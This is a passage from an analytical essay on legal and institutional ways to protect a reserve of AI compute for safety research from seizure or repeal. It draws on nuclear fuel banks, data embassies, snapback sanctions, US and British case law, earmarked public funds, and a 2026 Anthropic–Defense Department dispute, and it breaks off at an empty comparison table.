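The buyer pays the market price in advance, so the bank can restock. Most of these conditions rely on findings that the IAEA already makes for other reasons, so it doesn't have to start a new investigation in the middle of a crisis. A compute agreement could also rely on an inspectorate's routine findings, if AI had an inspectorate.

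The bank's clean record is only modest evidence that immunities prevent seizure, because Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country and has little reason to seize 90 tonnes of it. Few potential hosts have so many AI chips that they would have as little reason to seize 18 million more. Harack and colleagues suggest dividing neutral computing among several countries, so that none of them can extract concessions by threatening to shut it down. This would also limit how much any one host could seize.

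### Data embassies

Estonia has used a similar legal form for computers. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases in a data centre there, in case an invasion or a cyberattack destroyed the originals. The law on embassies was not written for data centres, so the two countries gave the site similar protections by treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and the equipment is immune from search and seizure.

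Other governments may soon find such treaties easier to write, because a shared framework could replace some of the terms that countries now negotiate case by case. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* describes this framework, which the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain wrote for countries that host another country's data and compute. It covers access rights, audits, encryption and how to leave the arrangement.

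Chips can serve as collateral only if the host is able to take them, but a data embassy protects the owner from the host. A state that placed its chips in an ordinary data embassy would therefore have posted no collateral, at least in law. The treaty would need an exception that ends the immunity when a named body finds a breach. Until such a finding, immunity is useful because it makes an opportunistic seizure plainly illegal and reassures the depositor about its data.

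The treaty should also specify who operates the data center. If an American cloud company does, the US government can pressure it at home, so the chips may be less exposed to forfeiture than their location abroad suggests.

### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

Someone still has to decide that a breach has occurred, and a powerful depositor will have allies who try to block that decision. Negotiators faced this problem in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran broke the limits, the Security Council would normally have needed a new resolution to reimpose the sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

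Under the Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure, any participant could notify the UN Security Council of significant non-performance. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back, but could not use its veto to stop them from returning. Patell and Guest cite this as a precedent for automatic penalties.

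Britain, France and Germany began the countdown to restoring the sanctions on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got only four of the Council's fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

The procedure therefore worked as its drafters intended, but Russia and China rejected the result as legally void. A vote cannot make governments enforce a penalty they oppose, but a host with physical control of the chips could enforce a forfeiture without those governments' help.

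Snapback had also failed to keep Iran within the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Iran had already suffered much of the penalty, as Sri Lanka had after losing American aid, so the threat of more had less effect. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving. An agreement on compute should specify whether a state that withdraws can still file a complaint.

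If the collateral is chips, a 30-day wait would give an aggressor another month to use them. The host could instead cut off remote access as soon as it received a complaint, then destroy the chips after 30 days unless a vote had stopped the process. But a false complaint could then cost the depositor more than $32 billion, the value of a month's use of 18 million chips at $2.50 an hour each. Anyone entitled to complain should therefore have its own deposit at risk, which is easier to arrange if both rivals have moved chips to neutral territory at the same pace.

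## Laws that bind a future government

Most reserves will stay in their home country, under laws that the government can change. Suppose a legislature passes an act that reserves the 10,000 chips for safety research until 2031. The next legislature can usually repeal it by a simple majority. Democracies mostly accept this because a majority that could make its laws permanent would deprive later voters of their say.

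Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that legislatures should be allowed to protect a statute from repeal by their successors, since they already constrain those successors by borrowing money and signing treaties. Courts have not accepted this argument, so a government that wants to bind its successors needs another way to do it.

### Britain

In Britain the rule has almost no exceptions, and it covers promises about compensation. A 1919 act set how much the government had to pay for land it took, and provided that any conflicting terms in other acts would have no effect. A 1925 act set a lower price for slum property. Ellen Street Estates, a property company, claimed the higher amount, but in 1934 the Court of Appeal decided that the later act prevailed, because Parliament cannot restrict the form of its future laws.

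Parliament can cancel a debt after a court has confirmed it. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1964 that the government owed compensation. In 1965 Parliament retrospectively abolished the right to that compensation. British judges can now declare that a statute violates the property rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, but they still have to apply the statute.

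### Three American cases

American legislatures face more limits. The Constitution's Contracts Clause bars states, but not Congress, from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". An early test of the clause began in 1795, when Georgia's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold a huge area of western land to speculators. Their successors revoked the sale, declared that it had never legally happened and had the original law burned in public, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts.

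In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia's repeal of a land sale could not take away rights that people had already acquired. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal an earlier one's general laws, but held that it cannot undo a transfer already made under them. "The past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power," he wrote, in a passage that Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause* reprints. A state would therefore find it harder to recover chips it had already transferred to a trust than chips it had only promised in an act. But the ruling did not get the Georgia buyers the land. Congress paid $5 million in 1814 to acquire the territory and settle the private claims, according to the case summary *Fletcher v. Peck*.

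New York and New Jersey promised buyers of their Port Authority's bonds that the authority would spend very little of its revenue on passenger trains. Twelve years later, the states repealed the promise so that they could subsidise commuter railways with higher bridge and tunnel tolls. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down the repeal by four votes to three. According to Oxford University Press, the majority wanted judges to be stricter when a state breaks its own contract than when it interferes with a private one.

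A state can still repeal its promise if the repeal is "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose", the test given in LexPlug's *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey*. A state also cannot bargain away some powers, such as its power to take property for public use. The promise to the bondholders was binding partly because the U.S. Supreme Court considered it "purely a financial obligation". A state could therefore bind itself to spend certain revenue on a compute reserve, but it probably could not make a binding promise not to seize the chips in an emergency.

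Congress has more freedom than the states, but the government may have to pay damages when Congress uses it. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. According to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Winstar Corp*, they let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill", an accounting entry created by the takeover, towards their required capital. Congress prohibited this in 1989, and banks relying on it looked short of capital. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could change the law but held the government liable for damages.

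The government had argued that it could not give up its power to legislate unless a contract said so unmistakably. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the contracts did not limit this power and only insured the banks against the cost of a change in the law. A federal contract for the chip reserve should likewise promise to pay a stated sum if a new law ends the reserve, because that is easier to enforce than a promise not to pass such a law.

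The sum owed for a breach needs to be in the contract from the start. In a later savings-and-loan case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed that Congress had breached a contract by removing promised benefits, but it limited the damages to what the original contract allowed. The court held that a later agreement did not entitle the plaintiffs to more.

Collecting the money can also take longer than the promise was meant to last. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in *Winstar*, won $909 million in 1999, lost that award on appeal and secured a final award of $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* described its case as one of about 30 remaining from an original total of about 122. A five-year compute reserve would have ended long before an award that took fifteen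 years, and its chips would be obsolete.

### Forbidding a taking or charging for it

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gives the usual terms for the difference between these cases. Under a property rule, nobody may take an asset unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the owner's agreement by paying a price that a court or another outsider sets. Something close to a property rule protected the Port Authority's bondholders, because the states had to keep the promise, while a liability rule protected the banks in *Winstar*.

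The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause also gives owners a liability rule, requiring the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Since courts interpret public use broadly, owners can usually contest only the price. Liability rules are useful when any one of many owners could hold out for an extravagant price, as in Calabresi and Melamed's example of a town that wants to build a park on land with a thousand owners. A government that needs chips from many companies to deal with a cyberattack could face the same problem.

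Compensation normally means market value, so the penalty L in the earlier condition for keeping a promise equals what an ordinary buyer would pay for the chips. This deters a government only if the chips are worth no more to it than that. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a year's use of the reserve costs $219 million, and a government that expected $1 billion of military benefit would pay that and take the chips.

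In a crisis, the owner may not even receive the market price. *United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned a tugboat that the American government had requisitioned during the Second World War. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for the part of the price that its own wartime demand had created. If a similar rule applied to compute, and the government's demand raised the price of a chip-hour from $2.50 to $10, the trust might still get only $219 million for the year. That would rent about 2,500 replacement chips, or none if the government had taken all the spare capacity.

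If the government seized a trust's chips, the trust would at least have a claim to compensation, but a trust that held only a contract for computing capacity could receive nothing. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire plate output for the year, and a firm called Omnia lost its contract to buy some of that plate below the market price. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

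### Powers over private chips and models

The table lists several ways officials can reach privately held compute or models. The first four are American and the last is British.

| Power | What officials can do | What they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eminent domain | Take chips, a data centre or possibly a copy of the weights for public use | Market value |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies fill defence orders first and direct how they allocate services and facilities | The normal price for the order, but nothing to customers who have to wait |
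| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest | Usually nothing |
| Export controls | Refuse permission to send chips or sensitive technology abroad | Usually nothing |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Requisition or confiscate property in an emergency | Only what the emergency regulations provide |

The Defense Production Act poses the most direct threat to a reserve in a commercial data centre. Congress passed it in 1950 and has to renew most of it periodically. The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, but the government can still require companies to fill its orders first. The act also protects a company from damages for breaking other contracts to comply, so if a cloud operator gave the trust's computing hours to the military under such an order, the trust could not recover its losses from the operator.

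Export controls matter most to the escrow arrangement. If the agent may release the model only to a laboratory abroad, the government could block the release by refusing a licence. Emergency sanctions could similarly affect a trust with foreign keyholders or research partners.

Courts can stop a seizure that no law authorises. In April 1952 President Truman took over most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. This protects a reserve only until Congress authorises its seizure.

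### How Intel's grants became shares

A government can also change the conditions on money it has promised but not yet paid. In November 2024 the US Department of Commerce awarded the chipmaker Intel up to $7.86 billion in grants for new factories. Intel was to receive the money in stages as it reached agreed milestones, so the government still held most of it when the Trump administration took office.

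In August 2025 the administration agreed to use $5.7 billion of the unpaid grants, and $3.2 billion from a separate defence programme, to buy Intel shares. The government paid $20.47 each for 433.3 million shares, almost a tenth of the company. The market price that day was $24.80, so the shares were worth about $1.9 billion more than the government paid. Earlier that month, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

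Intel consented to the deal, which freed it from some conditions on the grants it had already received, including a duty to share profits. No court decided whether the government could have withheld the rest of the grants. But the government still held the money Intel was negotiating for. A government that promised to buy 2,000 new chips for the reserve every year could likewise demand something in return before each delivery.

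### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, led to threats against the company's entire business. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department began to demand that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of the model.

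On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

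Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department relied on two statutes, which led to cases in two courts.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a hearing, and exceeded the first statute, which requires a supply chain risk to involve an adversary. She made her temporary March order permanent, but left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

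In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this act covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

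Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

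Both rulings remained in effect in November 2026, so Anthropic had defeated the wider boycott but was still excluded from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing a month later. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

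In the dispute, the government used its power as a customer against Anthropic and took none of its property. The company's unrebutted evidence was that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the 10,000-chip reserve is worth about $1.1 billion over five years. A developer under that much pressure might hand over the reserve without a requisition order, and nobody would then owe the researchers compensation. An independent trustee with no government customers would be harder to threaten.

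Seventeen former national security officials made a related argument in support of a rehearing. They told the court that no company can keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority's reasoning might also apply to hardware, such as chips that a supplier has built to run only approved jobs.

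The two courts moved at very different speeds. Lin issued her first order within a month of the ultimatum's deadline. The appeals court took 200 days to decide the case and refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, partly because it did not want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict. If the government had taken the 10,000 chips for those 200 days, the researchers would have lost 48 million chip-hours, worth $120 million.

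### What it takes to undo each device

A government that wants to protect the reserve from its successors can choose among several legal devices.

| Device | Who must agree to undo it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Clause in the US Constitution | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then 38 of the 50 states | 100 days at the fastest, in 1971 |
| Supermajority rule in an ordinary law | Usually a simple majority of the legislature | As long as it takes to pass a new law |
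| Independent agency | A simple majority to abolish it; sometimes the president alone to replace its members | Months for a law, a day for a dismissal |
| Contract with damages | Nobody else, if the government is willing to pay | The breach is immediate, but payment can take years |
| Treaty with arbitration | The government alone can usually withdraw after giving notice | Often a year, and longer for existing investments |

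Constitutional clauses are the hardest to repeal, but judges can weaken them without changing the text. In 1934, during the Great Depression, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures despite the Contracts Clause. A constitution can also change quickly when enough politicians agree. In March 2025 German party leaders proposed loosening the constitutional limit on borrowing, mainly to spend more on defence, and both houses of parliament approved the change by two-thirds majorities within 17 days. Defence is also a likely reason for a government to want the chips.

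Supermajority rules have little force if the legislature can avoid them with an ordinary law. Under a British act of 2011, the government normally needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to call an early election. On 28 October 2019 it got 299 of the 434 votes it needed. The next day the Commons approved a one-off election bill, which required only a simple majority and became law on 31 October.

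An independent agency could hold the chips and decide who uses them. Its staff would have the expertise that courts and escrow agents lack, and ministers could not give them daily instructions. But an agency's independence usually comes from an ordinary law. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several agencies whom Congress had tried to protect from dismissal, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. A new president could try to gain control of the chips the same way, by replacing the people who run the agency.

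A contract with damages lets the government break its commitment but requires it to pay if it does. In the United States, a permanent fund covers most court judgments against the federal government, so a winning plaintiff does not need Congress to vote for the money. This makes payment more likely, although Congress could change the law that created the fund.

Many investment treaties let a foreign investor take a dispute about compensation to an international tribunal instead of the government's own courts, and the tribunal can order the state to pay damages. The state can withdraw from the treaty, but a "sunset clause" often protects existing investments for years afterwards. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, withdrawal takes effect after one year and the protection lasts another 20 years.

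Spain's solar subsidies tested this device. From 2007 Spain promised high prices for solar power, and investors built plants they could not move. The government later cut the payments as their cost grew. Foreign investors brought more than 50 claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, and tribunals awarded them well over €1 billion. Spain has resisted paying, and the European Commission regards payment to investors from other EU countries as unlawful state aid. Spanish investors could not use the treaty, and Spain's courts upheld most of the cuts.

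A treaty would therefore protect the chip reserve only if the partner or trustee counted as a foreign investor. The partner or trustee would need to arrange this before a dispute was foreseeable. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed a claim against Australia by a Hong Kong company in the Philip Morris group, because the group had transferred its Australian business to that company when a dispute over cigarette packaging was already foreseeable.

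### England after 1688

The best-known historical argument about binding governments concerns England, where Parliament could legally repeal any promise. English kings had a poor record as borrowers, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying more than £1 million he owed to London bankers. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the government's promises credible. Parliament gained control of public finance, and judges later gained protection from dismissal by the Crown. The king could no longer default on his own, and Parliament represented many people with wealth to protect.

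The evidence is that people lent the government far more money. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s.

In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) find that interest rates on British debt remained high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also tended to move with Dutch rates, so some of the later fall probably had causes outside Britain. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

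This weakens the claim that a new constitution quickly persuaded lenders. The growth in borrowing still suggests some trust, since people who expected another royal default would have been unlikely to lend so much. But Britain was at war with France for most of the 1690s and offered high rates because it badly needed money, so the larger debt is not clear proof that trust had grown.

Stasavage (2002) adds that government borrowing tended to be cheaper when the Whigs, who had closer ties to the government's creditors, controlled Parliament. If he is right, lenders relied on the interests of the people who could change the law as well as on the law. Researchers would similarly be safer if many legislators represented districts with universities that used the reserve.

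The delay is a serious problem for a five-year promise. In the earlier two-stage game, the partner needs to be more than 83 percent confident before it contributes $250 million. If lenders took decades to trust Parliament fully, the partner is unlikely to be that confident in a new compute law in its first year. It would have good reason to refuse to pay until the trust owned the chips.

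## How public money held for a purpose has fared

No large compute trust has yet been through a budget crisis or a change of government, so a partner deciding whether to contribute has no direct record to consult. The closest record is of the many funds governments have created for one purpose and promised not to spend on anything else, some of them decades ago.

### Two ways to save for nuclear clean-up

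The American nuclear industry has to pay for burying spent fuel and dismantling closed reactors, both of which happen long after it has sold the electricity. The federal government holds the money for burial, while most of the money for dismantling is in trusts outside the operators' control.

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund and passed the cost on to their customers. In return, the Department of Energy signed contracts to start taking the utilities' spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The department still has nowhere to put the fuel. The Obama administration abandoned the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 2010, and more than 99,000 tons of fuel remain at 75 sites, according to a congressional hearing memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026).

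The Nuclear Waste Fund looks healthy on paper. Its balance was $51.4 billion in September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Since 1983 the waste programme has taken in $62.9 billion, including some defence money, and spent $11.5 billion. In the 2025 financial year the fund earned about $1.9 billion, and the department drew only $11.7 million from it for work such as managing the fund's investments, providing legal services and guarding the Yucca Mountain site (Department of Energy, 2025).

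Nobody raided the Nuclear Waste Fund's balance, but it consists of government securities, and the cash behind them has already been spent, as David Bearden of the Congressional Research Service and Kim Cawley of the Congressional Budget Office explained to a House subcommittee in 2015. Suppose a utility paid $100 in 1990. The Treasury credited the fund with $100 of securities and used the cash for general spending, so that year's deficit was $100 smaller. To spend the $100 on a repository now, Congress has to vote for it, and the government has to raise the cash again through taxes or borrowing. Bearden (2015) points out in *Nuclear Waste Fund* that the spending also counts towards the limits on annual appropriations, however large the fund's balance, so a repository competes with everything else Congress wants to fund.

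Cawley (2015), in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, calls the Nuclear Waste Fund "an accounting mechanism". He calculates that by 2015 utilities had paid in $14 billion more than the government had spent from it. The government was tempted to keep collecting the fees and put off the spending, which it could do without seizing any money.

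Those who had paid the fee sued and won several times. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that the department could not keep charging it while there was no viable alternative to Yucca Mountain, as ELR's *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013) summarises. That ended payments of about $750 million a year. The same court also ordered the nuclear regulator to resume its review of the site, but neither ruling could make Congress fund a repository.

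Utilities have also won damages for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. The government has paid $12.2 billion so far, and the department estimates that it could owe up to $44 billion more, so the total could exceed the balance of the fund. An appeals court upheld another $145 million in September (Goldberg 2026, *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*). But the damages come from the permanent fund for court judgments, so no department or congressional committee has to give anything up to pay them. They therefore put much less pressure on the people who can end the breach.

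An audit would not have revealed any of this. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) reports that the accountants found the fund's statements fair in all material respects. The accountants criticised controls over who could use the fund's computer systems, but their job did not include asking why the fuel was still at the power stations.

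The fund may also face a more direct attempt to redirect it. *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, a POWER commentary that opposes reprocessing, warns that some people want the fund to pay for this process, which extracts reusable material from spent fuel. No law has yet allowed this use, but the Department of Energy has signed memoranda with six states about possible sites for fuel-cycle work that could include reprocessing.

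### Trusts for dismantling reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* requires an operator that saves money to dismantle a nuclear plant to keep it apart from its own assets and outside its administrative control. A government agency or regulated institution in the United States must hold the money. Before dismantling begins, the holder must give the NRC 30 working days' notice of most payments and may not make them if the NRC objects in writing. If the operator is not a traditional utility, it also may not direct individual investments, its trustee may not buy its shares, and the NRC can block changes to the terms.

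At the end of 2024, nuclear decommissioning trusts held about $84 billion for 94 working reactors and $11.5 billion for 23 that had closed permanently. Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings*, reports that every operator showed it could pay for decommissioning, though some closed plants needed guarantees beyond the trust.

Operators have misused some of the money in decommissioning trusts. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), a review commissioned by the NRC's inspector general, describes four violations found in 2023 and 2024, involving a total of $266,000. This is about $23 for every $1 million in the closed reactors' trusts.

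The true figure may be higher, because the inspectors who found these payments had no financial training and the NRC's staff rarely used the spot checks available to them. In 11 of 62 annual reports, spending exceeded the estimate and the operator gave no explanation. The advance-notice rule also generally stops applying once dismantling begins, which is when most of the money leaves the trust.

The NRC also loosens the purpose by granting exemptions that let operators use trust money to store spent fuel or restore a site. Operators need the storage because the government has not taken the fuel, so the failure of the Nuclear Waste Fund has created claims on the trusts. At Palisades in Michigan, the owner kept withdrawing money after it decided to restart the reactor instead of dismantling it. The owner said the withdrawals reimbursed it for earlier dismantling work. The assessment found no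 NRC rule that required an operator in this position to give details.

Even so, the trusts have come much closer to serving their purpose than the Nuclear Waste Fund has. This is partly because the operator does not hold the money and cannot rewrite the NRC's rules, whereas Congress made the promise about spent fuel and also decides each year whether to pay for it. The trusts also have an easier task, because a reactor can be dismantled where it stands, while a repository needs a site, and Nevada fought the chosen one for decades. With a willing host state, the Nuclear Waste Fund might have worked despite its legal form.

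The NRC requires far less of government owners. A federal agency with a reactor may simply state that it will obtain the money when necessary. The value of that statement depends on what a later government wants to do. OpenAI made the same kind of promise about its compute.

### Argentina's pension accounts

Outside trustees protect dismantling money from the operator, but they could not stop a legislature from taking it. In 2008 Argentina's legislature took pension savings that private companies managed. Many workers had been paying their contributions into individual accounts with these companies since 1994. By October 2008 about 9.5 million people had accounts, worth roughly $30 billion in all.

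The government had been largely unable to borrow in foreign credit markets since its default in 2001. Tax revenue was weakening, and large debt payments were due the following year. On 21 October President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed to end the private system and move the accounts into a public fund. She argued that this would protect pensioners from the financial crisis, and the argument had some merit because the accounts had lost value and the companies charged high fees. Congress passed the law within a month.

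Savers received a claim to a state pension in place of their accounts. The law reserved the money for pensions, but the public fund could invest it in Argentina, and it bought government debt and financed housing and infrastructure. The government gained a large lender that it controlled, as well as several billion dollars a year in new contributions.

Some of the assets were in the United States, where a New York judge froze them for bondholders whom Argentina had not repaid. An appeals court lifted the freeze in 2009. Custody abroad therefore kept the assets from the government briefly, but this did not benefit the savers.

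Neither private ownership nor millions of account holders had protected the money. The government had taken smaller steps first. In 2001, shortly before it defaulted, it pressed the pension companies to accept more of its debt, and by 2008 government debt made up over half of their assets. A trustee of compute could watch for similar steps, such as a rule requiring a share of the reserve to serve government projects.

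### Ireland's pension reserve

Ireland's National Pensions Reserve Fund belonged to the state from the start. The government began saving through it in 2001 for the pensions of an ageing population. The law required the government to pay in 1 percent of national income every year and barred withdrawals before 2025. An independent commission chose the investments. It had to seek the best commercial return, and the original law did not let it buy Irish government debt.

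These rules were careful, but they were all in an ordinary statute. When Irish banks began to fail, parliament passed a law in March 2009 that let the finance minister direct the commission to invest in them. The fund put €7 billion into Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks that year. In November 2010 the government agreed a rescue with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, to which Ireland contributed €17.5 billion, including €10 billion from the fund. The fund's investments in the two banks eventually reached €20.7 billion.

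Ireland faced a real emergency. Investors were demanding very high interest to lend to the state, and a collapse of the banks would have hurt future pensioners too. The state later recovered more than it had put into Bank of Ireland and most of what it had put into Allied Irish Banks. The country might have been worse off if nobody could have touched the fund.

In 2014 the Irish government turned what was left of its pension reserve into a fund for investing in the domestic economy, even though the worst of the crisis had passed. The 2009 law had not required the government to refill the reserve. Ireland has since created another long-term savings fund, the Future Ireland Fund, which it does not plan to draw on until the 2040s, though parliament can also amend the law that governs this fund.

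### Chad's oil money

The World Bank tried to solve the problem in Chad by setting up an account abroad and attaching conditions to its loans. In 2000 it approved support for a $3.7 billion project to pump oil from southern Chad through a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon. The International Finance Corporation (2001), the Bank's private-sector arm, called this an "unprecedented framework" for turning oil wealth into benefits for the poor.

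The oil companies paid Chad's royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London. The account first covered payments on the project loans and passed the rest to Chad. A Chadian law of 1999 reserved a tenth of this money for a fund for future generations and most of the remainder for priorities such as health, education and rural development. A committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending.

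The escrow agent could therefore make sure that lenders got their money, but it had no such control over whether a clinic got built, because by then the money was in Chad. The law also left out taxes on the oil companies' profits and income from later oil fields.

Oil began to flow in 2003. Prices rose, rebels threatened President Idriss Déby, and his government wanted to buy weapons. GlobalCapital's *World Bank suspends Chad loans* reports that parliament voted on 29 December 2005 to relax the law. The change, which took effect in January 2006, abolished the future generations fund and made security one of the priorities.

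Within days, on 6 January, the World Bank withheld new loans and suspended about $124 million it had already promised, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It also froze the London account, which was at Citibank, according to a Reuters report reposted by Prince Report (2008). For a few months the safeguard worked, and Chad could not get at its oil money.

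In April, with rebels attacking the capital, Chad's government threatened in turn to stop the flow of oil. The Bank agreed that month to resume lending. In July the two sides signed a memorandum under which Chad would spend 70 percent of all its revenue on reducing poverty. This covered more revenue than the old law, but GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reports aid groups' complaints that the deal kept arms spending among the priorities and did not restore the future generations fund.

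Chad did not keep this promise either. In September 2008 the World Bank ended its part in the project, saying that Chad had failed to comply (Arbogast 2009, *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation*). Chad had already repaid its remaining debt to the Bank. Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008) puts that debt at $65.7 million and the country's expected oil revenue that year at $1.4 billion, so Chad got out of the arrangement by paying about 17 days of oil revenue.

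The Bank had the most influence before the pipeline was built, when oil companies wanted its backing. After that, its influence shrank with every repayment while the oil became more valuable, as a mining company's does in an obsolescing bargain. A compute reserve would have the same weakness if the developer could end it by returning the partner's $250 million.

### Alaska's protected principal and unprotected earnings

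Alaska divided one fund so that politicians could spend only part of it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters would have to agree to change this.

The amendment treated the earnings differently, sending them to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", as Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017) explains. An ordinary law then created a yearly dividend for every eligible resident and set its size by a formula. The state began paying the dividend in 1982 and followed the formula for more than thirty years.

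Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, leaving a large budget deficit. In 2016 the formula required nearly $1.4 billion for dividends (Bohrer 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*). Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident received $1,022, about $1,000 less than the formula would have given. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

The plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017) argued that the 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution let the legislature set aside the Permanent Fund's earnings for dividends, so that the money went out automatically and the governor had nothing to veto. But another clause of the constitution stops the legislature from dedicating state revenue to a purpose in advance, and the Alaska Supreme Court held that the amendment had not exempted the earnings from that clause. According to Justia's summary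 of the ruling, the legislature has to appropriate the money each year, and the governor may veto it.

The dividend law had therefore never bound anyone in the way that many Alaskans believed. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes a complaint that governors and legislators could now ignore the dividend formula. The legislature has paid less than the formula provides every year since, including $1,000 a person in 2025, and it uses much of the fund's earnings to run the state.

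But the legislature has not spent the principal, and the whole fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. The constitutional rule is part of the reason. The legislature could also easily draw on several billion dollars of earnings, so it never had to choose between amending the constitution and closing the budget gap. If the 1976 amendment had protected the earnings too, legislators might have been under much more pressure to spend the principal.

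### The cases compared

| Fund | Holder | Location | Enforcer | Who benefits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
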